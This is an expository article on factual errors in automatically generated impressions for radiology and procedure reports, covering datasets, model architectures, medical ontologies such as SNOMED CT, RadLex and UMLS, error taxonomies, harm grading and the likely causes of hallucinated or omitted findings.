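# Factual errors in automatic summaries of radiology and procedure reports, and grounding them in medical ontologies

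## The radiology report, the summariser and the medical vocabularies

In a radiology report, a radiologist records the results of an imaging examination for the clinicians who treat the patient. A procedure report does the same for an intervention, such as the placement of a drain. Both usually end with an impression, a short conclusion that states what matters for the patient's care. Computer programs can now draft the impression from the detailed findings. The drafts read well, so their errors are easy to miss. A draft may contain a hallucination, which is a statement that the source report does not support, or an omission, which is a clinically important finding left out. One family of remedies, called grounding, ties what the program writes to an explicit source. That source can be the findings themselves or an ontology, a structured vocabulary that gives each medical concept an identifier,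 its synonyms and its relations to other concepts.

### The report and its readers

Most radiology reports have three sections. The background describes the examination and the reason for it, the findings section records in detail what the radiologist saw, and the impression states the conclusion. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a short example from a chest X-ray.

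| Section | Content (background and findings condensed) |
|---|---|
| Background | Frontal and side views of the chest, for comparison with two earlier examinations. Weakness, low blood sugar, leg swelling and tenderness. |
| Findings | Earlier coronary bypass surgery and apparently a new mitral valve. Heart mildly enlarged. Outlines of the central chest unchanged. A slight change in the lung tissue that suggests very mild congestion; no new focal opacity. A left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has gone, leaving mild scarring or collapse. Bones probably low in mineral. |
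| Impression | "Findings suggesting mild pulmonary congestion. Resolution of small left-side pleural effusion." |

The radiologist kept two of roughly eight observations. The background helps explain the choice, since a weak heart can cause both lung congestion and swollen legs, and nobody had asked about old surgery or thin bones. The impression calls the effusion "small", although the findings do not. The radiologist may have taken the size from the earlier films. If so, a program that receives only the findings cannot determine the size. When Trienes and colleagues ran a plain summariser on this report, its draft mentioned the congestion but left out the effusion.

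MacAvaney, Sotudeh and colleagues (2019), in *Ontology-Aware Clinical Abstractive Summarization*, describe the impression as often the main document that clinicians consult when they review a patient's history, and Trienes and colleagues note that it informs further treatment. An error there can therefore reach a doctor who never reads the findings that would correct it. Writing impressions by hand also takes time and produces mistakes, which is the usual argument for automating the task. MacAvaney and colleagues envisage a program that drafts the impression and a clinician who reviews it, making only occasional small edits. They add that a program might pick up points that the author of the report overlooked.

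### The reports that models learn from

A summariser learns from pairs of findings and impressions written by radiologists. Researchers later compare the machine's impression with the radiologist's, which is called the reference impression. Most published work uses two public collections of English reports, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and OpenI from Indiana University. Trienes and colleagues measured both after dropping very short texts and keeping only reports with exactly one findings section and one impression. They counted words and punctuation marks as tokens.

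| | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for training / validation / testing | 122,500 / 963 / 1,598 | 2,342 / 334 / 670 |
| Average length of findings | 56 tokens, 5.5 sentences | 37 tokens, 4.6 sentences |
| Average length of impression | 15 tokens, 1.6 sentences | 8 tokens, 1.4 sentences |
| Word pairs in the impression that are absent from the findings | 73.4% | 86.8% |

The percentage in the last row counts rewording as well as new content, so it doesn't show that radiologists made up most of what they wrote. Rewording alone can make the figure high, as the chest X-ray example shows. Counting hyphenated words as one, its impression has nine pairs of neighbouring words, and only "pleural effusion" also occurs in the findings. "Resolved" has become "resolution" and "suggestive of" has become "suggesting". The word "small", which the findings don't support, adds to the count in the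 same way as these harmless changes.

A bigger limitation is that both collections contain only chest X-ray reports. In *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization*, Chen, Varma and colleagues (2022) counted 128,003 usable reports in MIMIC-CXR and 3,268 in OpenI, and compared them with reports on other examinations from the Boston hospital that produced MIMIC-CXR. Findings sections averaged 49 words for chest X-rays, 205 for magnetic resonance scans of the abdomen and 174 for those of the pelvis. Chen and colleagues assembled 79,779 reports on CT and magnetic resonance scans of the head, neck, sinuses, spine, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and published them with the chest X-ray reports as a dataset called MIMIC-RRS. Some hospitals also let researchers use private archives. MacAvaney and colleagues used 41,066 reports of many kinds from MedStar Georgetown University Hospital,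 with findings averaging 136.6 tokens and impressions averaging 37.1. Most results in this field still come from chest X-ray reports, which are a fairly easy test for a summariser because their findings are so short.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the findings unchanged, while an abstractive summariser writes new text. MacAvaney and colleagues print a liver ultrasound report that shows why radiologists' own impressions are mostly abstractive. The findings mention multiple gallstones, and the impression gives their medical name, "cholelithiasis". The findings describe a bright liver with a coarse texture and a slightly bumpy outline, and the impression identifies the pattern as cirrhotic. The findings list current and earlier blood-flow speeds in a shunt, a channel doctors have placed through the liver, and the impression describes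 the shunt as open and the examination as stable. The first of these steps needs a synonym, but the other two need medical judgement, which copying cannot supply.

Researchers usually compare summarisers by ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two have in common, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, gaps allowed. The usual form is an F1 score from 0 to 100, which balances the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. ROUGE is a weak measure of factual accuracy, since writing "right" for "left" changes only one word.

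Even so, ROUGE is good enough to show the upper limit of extraction. Trienes and colleagues built an idealised extractor that used the radiologist's impression to choose up to three sentences, each time adding the one that raised the score most. It reached a ROUGE-1 of 44.0 on MIMIC-CXR and 30.5 on OpenI, where it selected no sentences for 15% of the reports. Without access to the impression, a realistic extractive model scored 32.7 and 23.6, while an abstractive model scored 46.3 and 60.1. MacAvaney and colleagues found a similar gap on the Georgetown reports, where two classic extractive methods scored about 28 and a plain abstractive network scored 37.2.

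The field has settled on abstractive summarisation, accepting the risk that a model that writes new sentences can write false ones. Extractive summarisation copies sentences the radiologist wrote about the patient, though these may be trivial or misleading out of context.

### How a model writes an impression

Before large language models, nearly every abstractive summariser for this task had two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token of the findings into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then produces the impression one token at a time. At each step it has a state vector, s, that represents the text produced so far, and it uses attention to pick out the part of the findings that matters for the next word.

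In the network that MacAvaney and colleagues describe, attention works as follows. Call the encoder's vector for the i-th token hᵢ. The network computes a score for each token, eᵢ = hᵢᵀWs, where W is a matrix of numbers that training has adjusted. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The context vector is the weighted sum of the token vectors, c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ. The decoder uses c and s to calculate a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the draft for the chest X-ray so far reads "resolution of left-sided pleural", a well-trained model will put most of its attention on "effusion" in the findings, and the context vector will make "effusion" the most probable next word. The program appends the word, updates the state and repeats these steps until it produces a special token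 that marks the end.

During training, the decoder receives the previous word of the radiologist's summary at each step. In use, it receives the word it has just produced, so an early error becomes part of the input for every later word. MacAvaney and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial sentences in parallel (five in their case) instead of committing to the single best word at each step, and returns the most probable sentence at the end.

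A fixed vocabulary is a handicap in medicine, where a report may contain a rare diagnosis or a measurement that the training data hardly ever included. The pointer-generator network deals with this by adding a way to copy. At each step it computes a number p between 0 and 1. The final probability of a word w is then

P(w) = p × (probability of w from the vocabulary) + (1 − p) × (total attention on the places where w occurs in the findings)

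When p is close to 0, the network in effect copies a token from the findings, even if the token is outside its vocabulary. This helps with "14 cm" or an unusual device name. However, the copied word can end up attached to the wrong finding, such as a "left" that described a different one.

MacAvaney and colleagues still used a recurrent encoder, a network that carries a running memory from token to token. The transformer, which has since replaced it almost everywhere, has no running memory. Each layer instead recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of the others, an operation called attention, so the vector for "effusion" can draw directly on "left-sided" and "resolved", however far apart the words are. The decoder applies attention to the words it has already written and then to the encoded findings, a step called cross-attention. Some summarisers add a second encoder for a guidance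 signal, an extra input such as selected sentences or ontology terms that directs the decoder's attention.

Transformers also made pretraining routine. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, then on pairs of findings and impressions. Chen and colleagues tested several such models, including BART and T5, against two earlier systems designed specially for radiology reports. The larger version of BART scored a ROUGE-1 of 51.7 on chest X-rays, against 48.4 and 51.0 for the special designs. The margin over the better one is small, but BART has no components designed for radiology, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a suitable pretrained model is a better starting point than a complicated architecture. Surprisingly, BioBART, a variant with extra pretraining on abstracts of biomedical papers, did slightly worse than BART itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that journal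 abstracts are written too differently from radiology reports. The same BART model scored only 33.9 on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which suggests that results on chest X-rays can overstate how well a summariser handles other kinds of scan.

Today's large language models are also transformers, but they are much larger, have had far more pretraining, and mostly have no separate encoder. The model receives the findings and an instruction as one text and extends it by repeatedly choosing a probable next token. The two main ways to use such a model for writing impressions are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a hospital's own reports and changes the model's weights, so the output becomes more like local practice, including any habit of mentioning things that are not in the findings. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and relies on the instruction, which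 may include a few worked examples. It needs no training data from the hospital, but the model will follow the hospital's conventions only as far as the prompt spells them out.

### SNOMED CT, RadLex and UMLS

Radiologists often use different terms for the same finding. Wang (2018), in *Standard Lexicons, Coding Systems and Ontologies for Interoperability and Semantic Computation*, gives the example of a sign of pneumonia that one radiologist calls "consolidation" and others call "airspace opacity", "parenchymal opacification" or "infiltrate". A program that only compares strings will treat these as four different findings. Medical vocabularies exist largely to solve this problem, and work on summarisation mainly uses three of them.

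SNOMED CT is a general clinical vocabulary for electronic health records, maintained by SNOMED International, a membership organisation of countries. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2026) lists the current international edition, November 2026, with a release date of 30 October. Filice and Kahn (2021), in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, counted 357,533 entities in SNOMED CT and reported that more than 80 countries use it. Each concept has a number, a unique fully specified name and any number of synonyms. Concept 22298006 is "myocardial infarction (disorder)", and its synonyms include "heart attack" and "MI". Each concept also has relations. An "is a" relation links it to a more general parent, as from type 2 diabetes to diabetes, and other relations record details such as the part of the body where a disorder occurs. For some concepts the relations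 form a full logical definition, so software can infer from them that a viral infection of the upper airways is also a respiratory infection.

RadLex has a narrower purpose. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) created it twenty years ago because general vocabularies lacked many of the terms that radiologists use. It is free for commercial and non-commercial users. RSNA put its size at over 75,000 terms in 2025. *Radiology Lexicon* (2025), its entry in the public ontology repository BioPortal, lists 46,900 classes for version 4.3, released in December 2025. The figures probably differ because the first counts terms and the second counts concepts. The entry also shows that about 92% of the classes (43,060) have no definition, and that version 4.3 came five years after version 4.2. Phrases that radiologists began using in between could well be missing.

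A RadLex record has an identifier that starts with RID, a preferred name, and often synonyms. RID4271, for example, is "hepatocellular carcinoma", with the synonyms "HCC" and "hepatoma". Wang explains the relations between records using the lung. "Left lung" is a kind of "lung", so "lung" is its parent. The left upper lobe is a part of the left lung rather than a kind of left lung, so RadLex links them through a separate relation, "has part", and files the lobe under "upper lobe of lung". Most of RadLex is anatomy. Filice and Kahn's breakdown has 38,165 anatomy entries, 2,230 clinical findings and 1,134 imaging observations. This makes RadLex more useful for checking where something is than for checking what it is.

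The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) joins other vocabularies together. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains it and gives access under a free licence. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. UMLS assigns one concept unique identifier (CUI) to entries in different vocabularies that mean the same thing. Separate files hold the names, relations, definitions and semantic types, which are broad categories such as "Disease or Syndrome". Filice and Kahn pointed out in 2021 that UMLS did not include RadLex, so a system that uses both has to connect them itself.

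Pleural effusion, the fluid around the lung in the chest X-ray example, appears in all three. Its UMLS identifier is C0032227. *Pleural effusion* in MedGen, a US government database that uses UMLS identifiers, gives the semantic type as "Disease or Syndrome" and defines the condition as an excessive amount of fluid in the pleural cavity. The listed synonyms are only plurals and inversions, such as "Effusion, Pleural". UMLS mostly adds links between vocabularies. The MedGen entry links to SNOMED CT concept 60046008. Under the same UMLS identifier, DisGeNET, a database of genes and diseases, lists J90 from the US system for recording diagnoses and D010996 from the index to the medical literature.

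SNOMED CT gives more detail about what an effusion is. Find-A-Code's *Pleural effusion 60046008*, a page of a commercial lookup service, places the concept under "disorder of pleura and pleural cavity", with "effusion" as its form and "pleural cavity structure" as its site. TermHub's *60046008 Pleural effusion*, which covers a subset of SNOMED CT from 2022, lists more specific concepts below it for effusion on both sides and effusion due to a tumour. The Dutch terminology server also has a concept for each side. Nictiz's *effusie van linker pleuraholte* is the entry for left pleural effusion, with the left pleural cavity as its site, and Nictiz's *effusie van rechter pleuraholte* is the equivalent entry for the right. CISMeF's *pleural effusion*, an entry in the terminology catalogue of Rouen University Hospital, lists the RadLex concept as RID34539, with "pleural effusion" as the preferred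 label.

The choice between these identifiers affects which errors a program can detect. Suppose a draft impression wrongly puts the resolved effusion on the right. A program that uses C0032227 for both the findings and the draft will miss the error, but one that uses the side-specific SNOMED CT concepts can detect it, since the two concepts differ. With either choice, the program has to get "resolved" from the sentence, because a concept record describes pleural effusion in general, not whether a given patient has one.

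The size of UMLS also causes difficulty. Blake, Novak and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUI-Curate* that its concepts overlap, are ambiguously worded and have inconsistent links to one another, so a single clinical idea is often spread over many identifiers. Their software gathers the identifiers that belong to one condition. To create a standard for testing it, they pooled candidate concepts from three of the source vocabularies, and two clinicians judged which ones counted as evidence for a given condition. The clinicians accepted 163 identifiers for chronic heart failure and 675 for ischaemic stroke. A findings section and an impression can therefore describe the same condition without sharing an identifier, even if a program matches the words to the concepts correctly.

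## Deciding what counts as a factual error

Whether a program compares words or concept identifiers, someone must first decide what a draft impression should agree with. Researchers use three standards and often mix them up: whether the findings support the draft, whether it matches the reference impression, and whether it is true of the patient.

### Support, match and truth

A summariser given the chest X-ray report described earlier might reproduce the radiologist's sentence saying that a "small" left pleural effusion has resolved. That draft would match the reference perfectly, and the findings support all of it except "small", which only the earlier films could confirm. If the draft instead mentioned the mild scarring or collapse on the left, it would be supported by the findings and probably true, but it wouldn't match the reference, because the radiologist left it out.

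Research on news summaries has terms for part of this distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary faithful if the document supports it and factual if it is true. It also separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. An extrinsic hallucination can be true. For example, one article about a London mayoral election did not give the year, but the journalist's summary and a model's summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues therefore tolerate true additions that improve a summary, although over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their tests were false. Their models are old now, but even with better models this tolerance is hard to defend for an impression, because general knowledge can't supply details such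 as the size of a patient's effusion.

A draft that matches the reference report can also be wrong because the radiologist was wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists check the text of 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Although senior colleagues had already reviewed every report in routine practice, the two radiologists found errors in 4.6% of them, including impressions that contradicted the findings, diagnoses with no basis in the findings, and references to the wrong side of the body. Some of these errors were only typing or formatting slips, so fewer than 4.6% of the reports contained a wrong fact that the two radiologists could identify. The figure also excludes anything the original radiologist overlooked on the images, because the text alone can't reveal it.

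For a program that receives only text, support is the fairest of the three standards, but it needs a rule for which inferences to allow. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) tested how much that rule matters. A language model wrote a clinical note from each of 100 medical consultation transcripts, and a model judged every claim in the notes. When the judge could accept only what the transcript stated explicitly, it flagged 35.2% of claims as hallucinations on average. When it could also accept synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in sources such as SNOMED CT, it flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The similar averages don't prove that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims, and Augnito is a vendor with an interest in the lower figure. Still, the notes were the same in both conditions, so the whole drop came from changes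 to the judge.

The liver ultrasound report that MacAvaney and colleagues printed raises the same problem. The radiologist's own conclusion that the liver looked cirrhotic would be a hallucination under a literal rule. A more workable rule is to accept what a radiologist would conclude from the findings alone and reject anything that needs further information about the patient, such as the size of an effusion on an earlier film.

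### A working list of errors

Many error lists in radiology are based on six types, which *FineRadScore* (2024) reproduces: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not contain, and an omitted comparison. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) still uses them, while *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) has twelve categories, including one for negation. These schemes compare a draft with a reference. The list below uses made-up examples and compares a draft with the findings instead.

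| Error | Findings | Draft impression | Could it change treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | No mention of a nodule | "Nodule in the right upper lobe" | Yes, it could lead to a needless CT scan |
| Contradicted finding | Heart mildly enlarged | "Normal heart size" | Sometimes; it could hide a sign of heart failure |
| Wrong side or location | Infiltrate in the left lower lobe | "Right lower lobe infiltrate" | Yes if the side is wrong, especially before a procedure |
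| Wrong severity | Very mild congestion | "Severe congestion" | Yes if it changes the urgency |
| Lost negation or uncertainty | No pneumothorax (air around the lung); possible pneumonia | "Pneumothorax. Pneumonia." | Yes, the patient could get a drain or antibiotics without needing them |
| False comparison | An opacity, and no earlier examination | "Stable opacity" | Sometimes; "stable" can end follow-up |
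| Invented communication or follow-up | No mention of a call | "Discussed with the referring doctor by telephone" | Yes, colleagues may assume the doctor knows |
| Omission | A new pneumothorax | No mention of it | Yes if the finding is important |

Some of these types overlap. For example, writing "pneumothorax" for "no pneumothorax" loses a negation and also contradicts the findings. Annotators need a rule for these cases, such as counting the error once under the narrower type, or their totals will not be comparable.

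Errors of the same type can differ in how much they matter. Several groups have written rules for judging the severity of errors in reports that models generate from images, and most of these rules apply equally to summaries of text. *CRIMSON* (2026) treats naming the wrong lung as a significant error, but confusing two positions within the same lobe as negligible. Similarly, writing "small" for "large" is significant, but writing "tiny" for "small" is not. Laterality deserves particular attention in procedure reports. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found that 45% of the hallucinations in summaries of clot-removal reports gave the wrong vessel side.

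How much an omission matters depends on why the patient had the scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) grades a negative finding by the clinical question it answers. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the CT scan to look for a clot in the lungs, but a routine one if nobody suspected a clot. A grader who sees only the findings and the draft cannot tell these cases apart, so the grader also needs the background section.

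False comparisons with earlier examinations are harder to grade. In *FineRadScore*, calling a consolidation "stable" when there is no earlier examination counts as an error that would not change management. That seems too lenient as a general rule. If the finding is a lung nodule, "stable" suggests that it has not grown, and a doctor may stop monitoring it. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) includes a draft that reports an "interval increase" in the fluid around both lungs, although the model had no earlier images to compare. A doctor who believed the draft might intensify treatment.

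Radiologists count most differences as harmless. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports in three versions each and insert up to seven errors per version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists compared each version with the original. They logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings and rated only 29% of the errors significant. A raw count of errors can greatly overstate the danger, and a language model can't safely replace a radiologist in deciding which errors are significant.

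### One hundred reports and four summarisers

In 2023, Trienes and colleagues counted the errors in generated impressions in detail. The models they tested are now outdated. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), residents found unsupported content in only 1.0% of the radiography reports and 1.5% of the CT reports that a recent language model had restructured, though restructuring doesn't require a model to choose which findings matter. The 2023 count is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the standard used to judge errors.

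Trienes and colleagues drew 100 reports at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and ran four summarisers on them. One was a plain model, one was also given sentences from the findings as guidance, and two were also given a graph of clinical terms. Six fifth-year medical students annotated the results, with three students per report, which produced 1,200 annotated summaries. Each student compared the four summaries of a report, shown in random order, with the radiologist's impression. They marked every passage that a summary omitted or added, and judged whether the location and severity of shared findings agreed.

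Trienes and colleagues started with the six error types that *FineRadScore* also uses, then expanded the scheme after two pilot rounds to 11 categories, plus a box for anything else. They kept an error if at least two of the three students had marked it. The ranges below show the lowest and highest values among the four systems.

| Difference from the reference impression | Share of summaries | Agreement between students |
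|---|---|---|
| None | 14–22% | |
| Omitted finding or interpretation | 43–52% | 0.64 |
| Omitted comparison | 15–19% | 0.34 |
| Omitted reference to an earlier report | 1–3% | 0.23 |
| Omitted communication or follow-up | 16–19% | 0.83 |
| Added finding or interpretation | 44–57% | 0.66 |
| Added comparison | 6–9% | 0.44 |
| Added reference to an earlier report | 0–1% | 0.08 |
| Added communication or follow-up | 3–8% | 0.65 |
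| Added finding that contradicts the reference | 0–3% | 0.26 |
| Incorrect location | 5–8% | 0.26 |
| Incorrect severity | 6–9% | 0.41 |
| Other | 21–29% | |

All four systems had trouble choosing the same findings as the radiologist. Errors about a finding's location or severity were much rarer, but the scheme undercounted them, because students could mark such an error only if the draft and the reference both mentioned the finding, and the drafts often left findings out. Vaguer differences went into the "other" box. Trienes and colleagues sorted the comments there and found 21 about imprecise locations, such as an opacity "behind the heart" where the reference specified the left lower lobe. Nine more were about certainty, for which the scheme had no category. Another 29 were about a finding that the draft had replaced with a different one, though some of these replacements were trivial,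 such as "intrathoracic process" for "cardiopulmonary process".

The agreement figures for omissions and additions are F1 scores, which show how far the students marked the same passages, with 1 meaning complete overlap. Those for location and severity are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than guessing. The students agreed fairly well on which findings were missing or added, but poorly on location and on contradictions, which are among the errors most likely to harm a patient. The vote then removed most of the disputed cases, leaving only five of the 34 contradictions that students had marked.

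### Two figures for contradictions

In the table, 0–3% of summaries contain additions that contradict the reference. Trienes and colleagues also checked the added findings automatically and found that 23–29% of them contradicted the report. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of all summaries, compared with the reference, while the second is a share of added findings, compared with the report.

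The students compared each draft with the radiologist's impression. The automatic check compared each added passage with the findings, one sentence at a time, using RadNLI, a model that classifies a pair of sentences as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral. A passage counted as a contradiction if RadNLI classified it as contradicting any sentence of the findings. For example, the findings might include "no pleural effusion" while the radiologist's impression mentions only mild congestion. If the draft adds a small effusion, the student records a plausible addition because the impression doesn't mention effusions, but RadNLI classifies it as a contradiction of the findings.

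The percentages also have different bases, since the students' figure is a share of all summaries and RadNLI's is a share of added passages. For the plain summariser, 23% of the additions comes to about a dozen contradictions in 100 summaries, which is still far more than the students found. The comparison with the findings is the most likely explanation, but RadNLI's own errors must also contribute. It classified only 77.8% of sentence pairs correctly in an earlier test, and checking an addition against every sentence gives it several chances to wrongly flag a contradiction.

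RadNLI classified between 32% and 35% of the additions as following from a sentence in the findings, so these were supported statements that the radiologist had chosen to leave out. It classified between 36% and 45% as neutral. If a hallucination is anything the findings do not support, the neutral additions belong with the contradictions, and about two thirds of all additions become suspect. That is probably too high, since RadNLI processes one sentence at a time and will miss a conclusion that draws on several. The true rate of hallucinated additions in this sample is unknown, since establishing it would have required a reader to check them against the full findings.

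Comparing a summary with the reference also cannot distinguish a serious omission from a matter of taste. In the training reports, Trienes and colleagues found 23 identical copies of a normal findings section with 15 different impressions, including "Normal chest radiograph", "No pneumonia" and "Normal. No evidence of mass." A second radiologist would therefore also have produced omissions and additions under this scheme. Trienes and colleagues did not annotate a second radiologist's impressions, so there is no human rate to compare with the 14–22% of summaries without errors. Some omissions were also unavoidable. If the reference mentions a telephone call that the radiologist made after the examination, a model that receives only the findings cannot include it.

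Corbière and colleagues count an abnormality as an error if the reference does not mention it. This is reasonable when the reference is a complete report, because leaving an abnormality out usually means the radiologist saw nothing wrong. But an impression deliberately leaves out most of the findings, so the same rule would label many correct statements as hallucinations.

### Grading errors by possible harm

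Trienes and colleagues gave a missed scar the same weight as a missed pneumothorax. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) developed a way to weigh errors. They used clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to compare prompts and ways of organising the task. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. All other errors were minor.

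| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into four kinds. Fabrications, which have no basis in the transcript, made up 43%. Negations, which deny a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%. The rest were confusions of unrelated topics (17%) or speculation about the cause of a condition (10%). Such speculation would also be a familiar fault in an impression, for example if the draft attributes an opacity described in the findings to pneumonia without a "possibly".

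Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, since 44% of hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the 450 notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Some of this gap may come from how the errors were counted, because a patient can mention the same symptom in several sentences. Even so, a safety check that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

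For major errors, the framework adds a risk assessment of the kind that medical device makers use. It rates the harm an error could do in five grades, from minor inconvenience to the death of several patients, and how often such errors occur in five bands, from under 1% to over 90%. It then combines the two ratings, so a rare error can still rank as a serious risk if it could kill someone.

The framework is more useful than the error rates, because all the model-written notes came from GPT-4, the experiments included prompts that worked badly, and Tortus AI, which built the system, employed all the authors. The major/minor test transfers easily to radiology, but counting every missing sentence does not, because an impression is supposed to leave out most of the findings. The grader needs to know the clinical question to decide which findings belong in the impression. Dropping the resolved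 effusion from the chest X-ray example would be a minor omission for most patients, but a major one for a patient waiting to have the fluid drained.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. It also reports hallucination rates in the literature from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between models and tasks explain part of that range, but differences in how hallucination is defined must also contribute, since Augnito's two rules gave rates that differed almost fourfold on the same notes.

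## Finding out why a fluent summary invents or drops findings

A developer can't tell from an error rate what to repair. If a draft reports a telephone call that nobody made, the model probably learned this from the impressions it trained on, and a better medical vocabulary won't help. If the draft puts an effusion on the wrong side, the training impressions may be sound. Researchers have suggested several causes, with better evidence for some than for others. A developer can test for most of them by changing one thing in the report or the training data and checking whether the draft changes.

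### Training rewards likely wording

Summarisers usually learn by maximum likelihood. For findings x and a reference impression with the words y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each word the radiologist wrote, and every word carries the same weight. Suppose the radiologist wrote "pneumothorax is seen", and the model gives "pneumothorax" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word. This adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. An even split between "continue" and "persist" in the next sentence also adds 0.69, although that choice only affects style, while the choice between "pneumothorax" and "no" could reverse the diagnosis.

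ROUGE doesn't detect the problem either. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) compares two drafts for a patient with a pneumothorax and fluid around both lungs. The draft that wrongly denies the pneumothorax has a ROUGE-L of 77 because the rest repeats the radiologist's wording, while a correct draft in slightly different words gets only 44. The paper also reports that about 30% of the outputs of an earlier neural summariser contained factual errors or inconsistencies.

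In training, the decoder continues the radiologist's text, but in use it continues its own, so it also isn't trained to continue after a mistake. This difference between training and use is called exposure bias. If the impression should start with "small effusion" but the decoder writes "no" first, the most probable next words may be "acute cardiopulmonary process", and the impression then omits the effusion.

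Zhang and colleagues improved factual agreement by changing the training objective while keeping the same network and reports, which is good evidence that the objective is part of the cause. But their method scores complete summaries that the model produced, so it both changes the loss and reduces exposure bias. We can't tell from the improvement how much each of them matters.

A preference for likely wording should also favour common findings over rare ones. *HalluCXR* (2026) found this pattern in models that interpret chest X-ray images. The models most often invented common findings, namely lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, and they missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. These rates won't carry over to text summarisers, which have an easier job because the findings section names the fracture in words. The same bias could still make a summariser leave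 out a rare finding.

A developer who has access to the model's probabilities can test for this directly by changing one decisive word in a copy of a reference impression and computing the probability of both versions given the findings. If the model assigns the correct version only a slightly higher probability, training has not made it sensitive enough to that word. To look for exposure bias, the developer can have the model complete the impression from the radiologist's first few words, then from its own, and compare the errors. Fewer errors after the radiologist's opening would point to exposure bias, although that opening also reveals what the radiologist thought important.

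A developer who can't see the model's probabilities can alter the report and check whether the summary changes to match. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced terms in the impressions of CT and MRI reports, for example "mild" with "severe", using a dictionary of 247 entries that a radiologist had checked. They then had six language models rewrite the original and altered impressions for patients. The best model, GPT-5-mini, fully reflected the substitutions in only 39–40% of cases and partly in another 42–43%. It missed 23.7% of the changes to anatomical terms, 22.3% of those to the degree of certainty and 21.2% of those to descriptors such as "substantial". When they deleted content, usually whole statements, its summaries reflected the change in 87–90% of cases. The weakness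 therefore seems to lie in single words, as the loss function would lead one to expect.

These figures probably overstate the problem for impressions. A writer explaining a report to a patient may drop a descriptor on purpose, and some impressions contained as many as 16 substitutions. A second language model decided what had changed, so some of the recorded misses may be its own errors. All six models were also more than a year old when the results appeared. The method would work well for impression writing, with the edits made in the findings section.

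### Impressions that contain more than the findings

Radiologists write impressions for colleagues, so they also record the phone calls they made and the tests they recommend. If the findings contain no evidence of a call, the model can't learn to tell whether one took place. It can only learn how often impressions mention calls, how radiologists word those mentions and which findings they tend to accompany. It will then add a call wherever one seems likely.

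Trienes and colleagues describe a case in which the radiologist reported air and fluid around the right lung as unchanged. The draft summary called the condition new and ended by stating that someone had paged the referring physician at 4:45 p.m. Another draft in the same sample also gave 4:45 p.m. as the time of a telephone call, although the radiologist had recorded a different time. Two drafts are weak evidence, but the repeated time looks more like a phrase from the training impressions than a random error. *RadTimeline* (2026) reports a similar fault in a 2023 text summariser, which generally captured the critical findings but occasionally made up details or inferred earlier history that was not in the report.

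Most evidence on false comparisons with earlier examinations comes from models that write reports from images. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which over 76% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports referred to earlier examinations. A model that trains on such reports but receives only one image will learn to write "stable" or "unchanged" as a matter of style.

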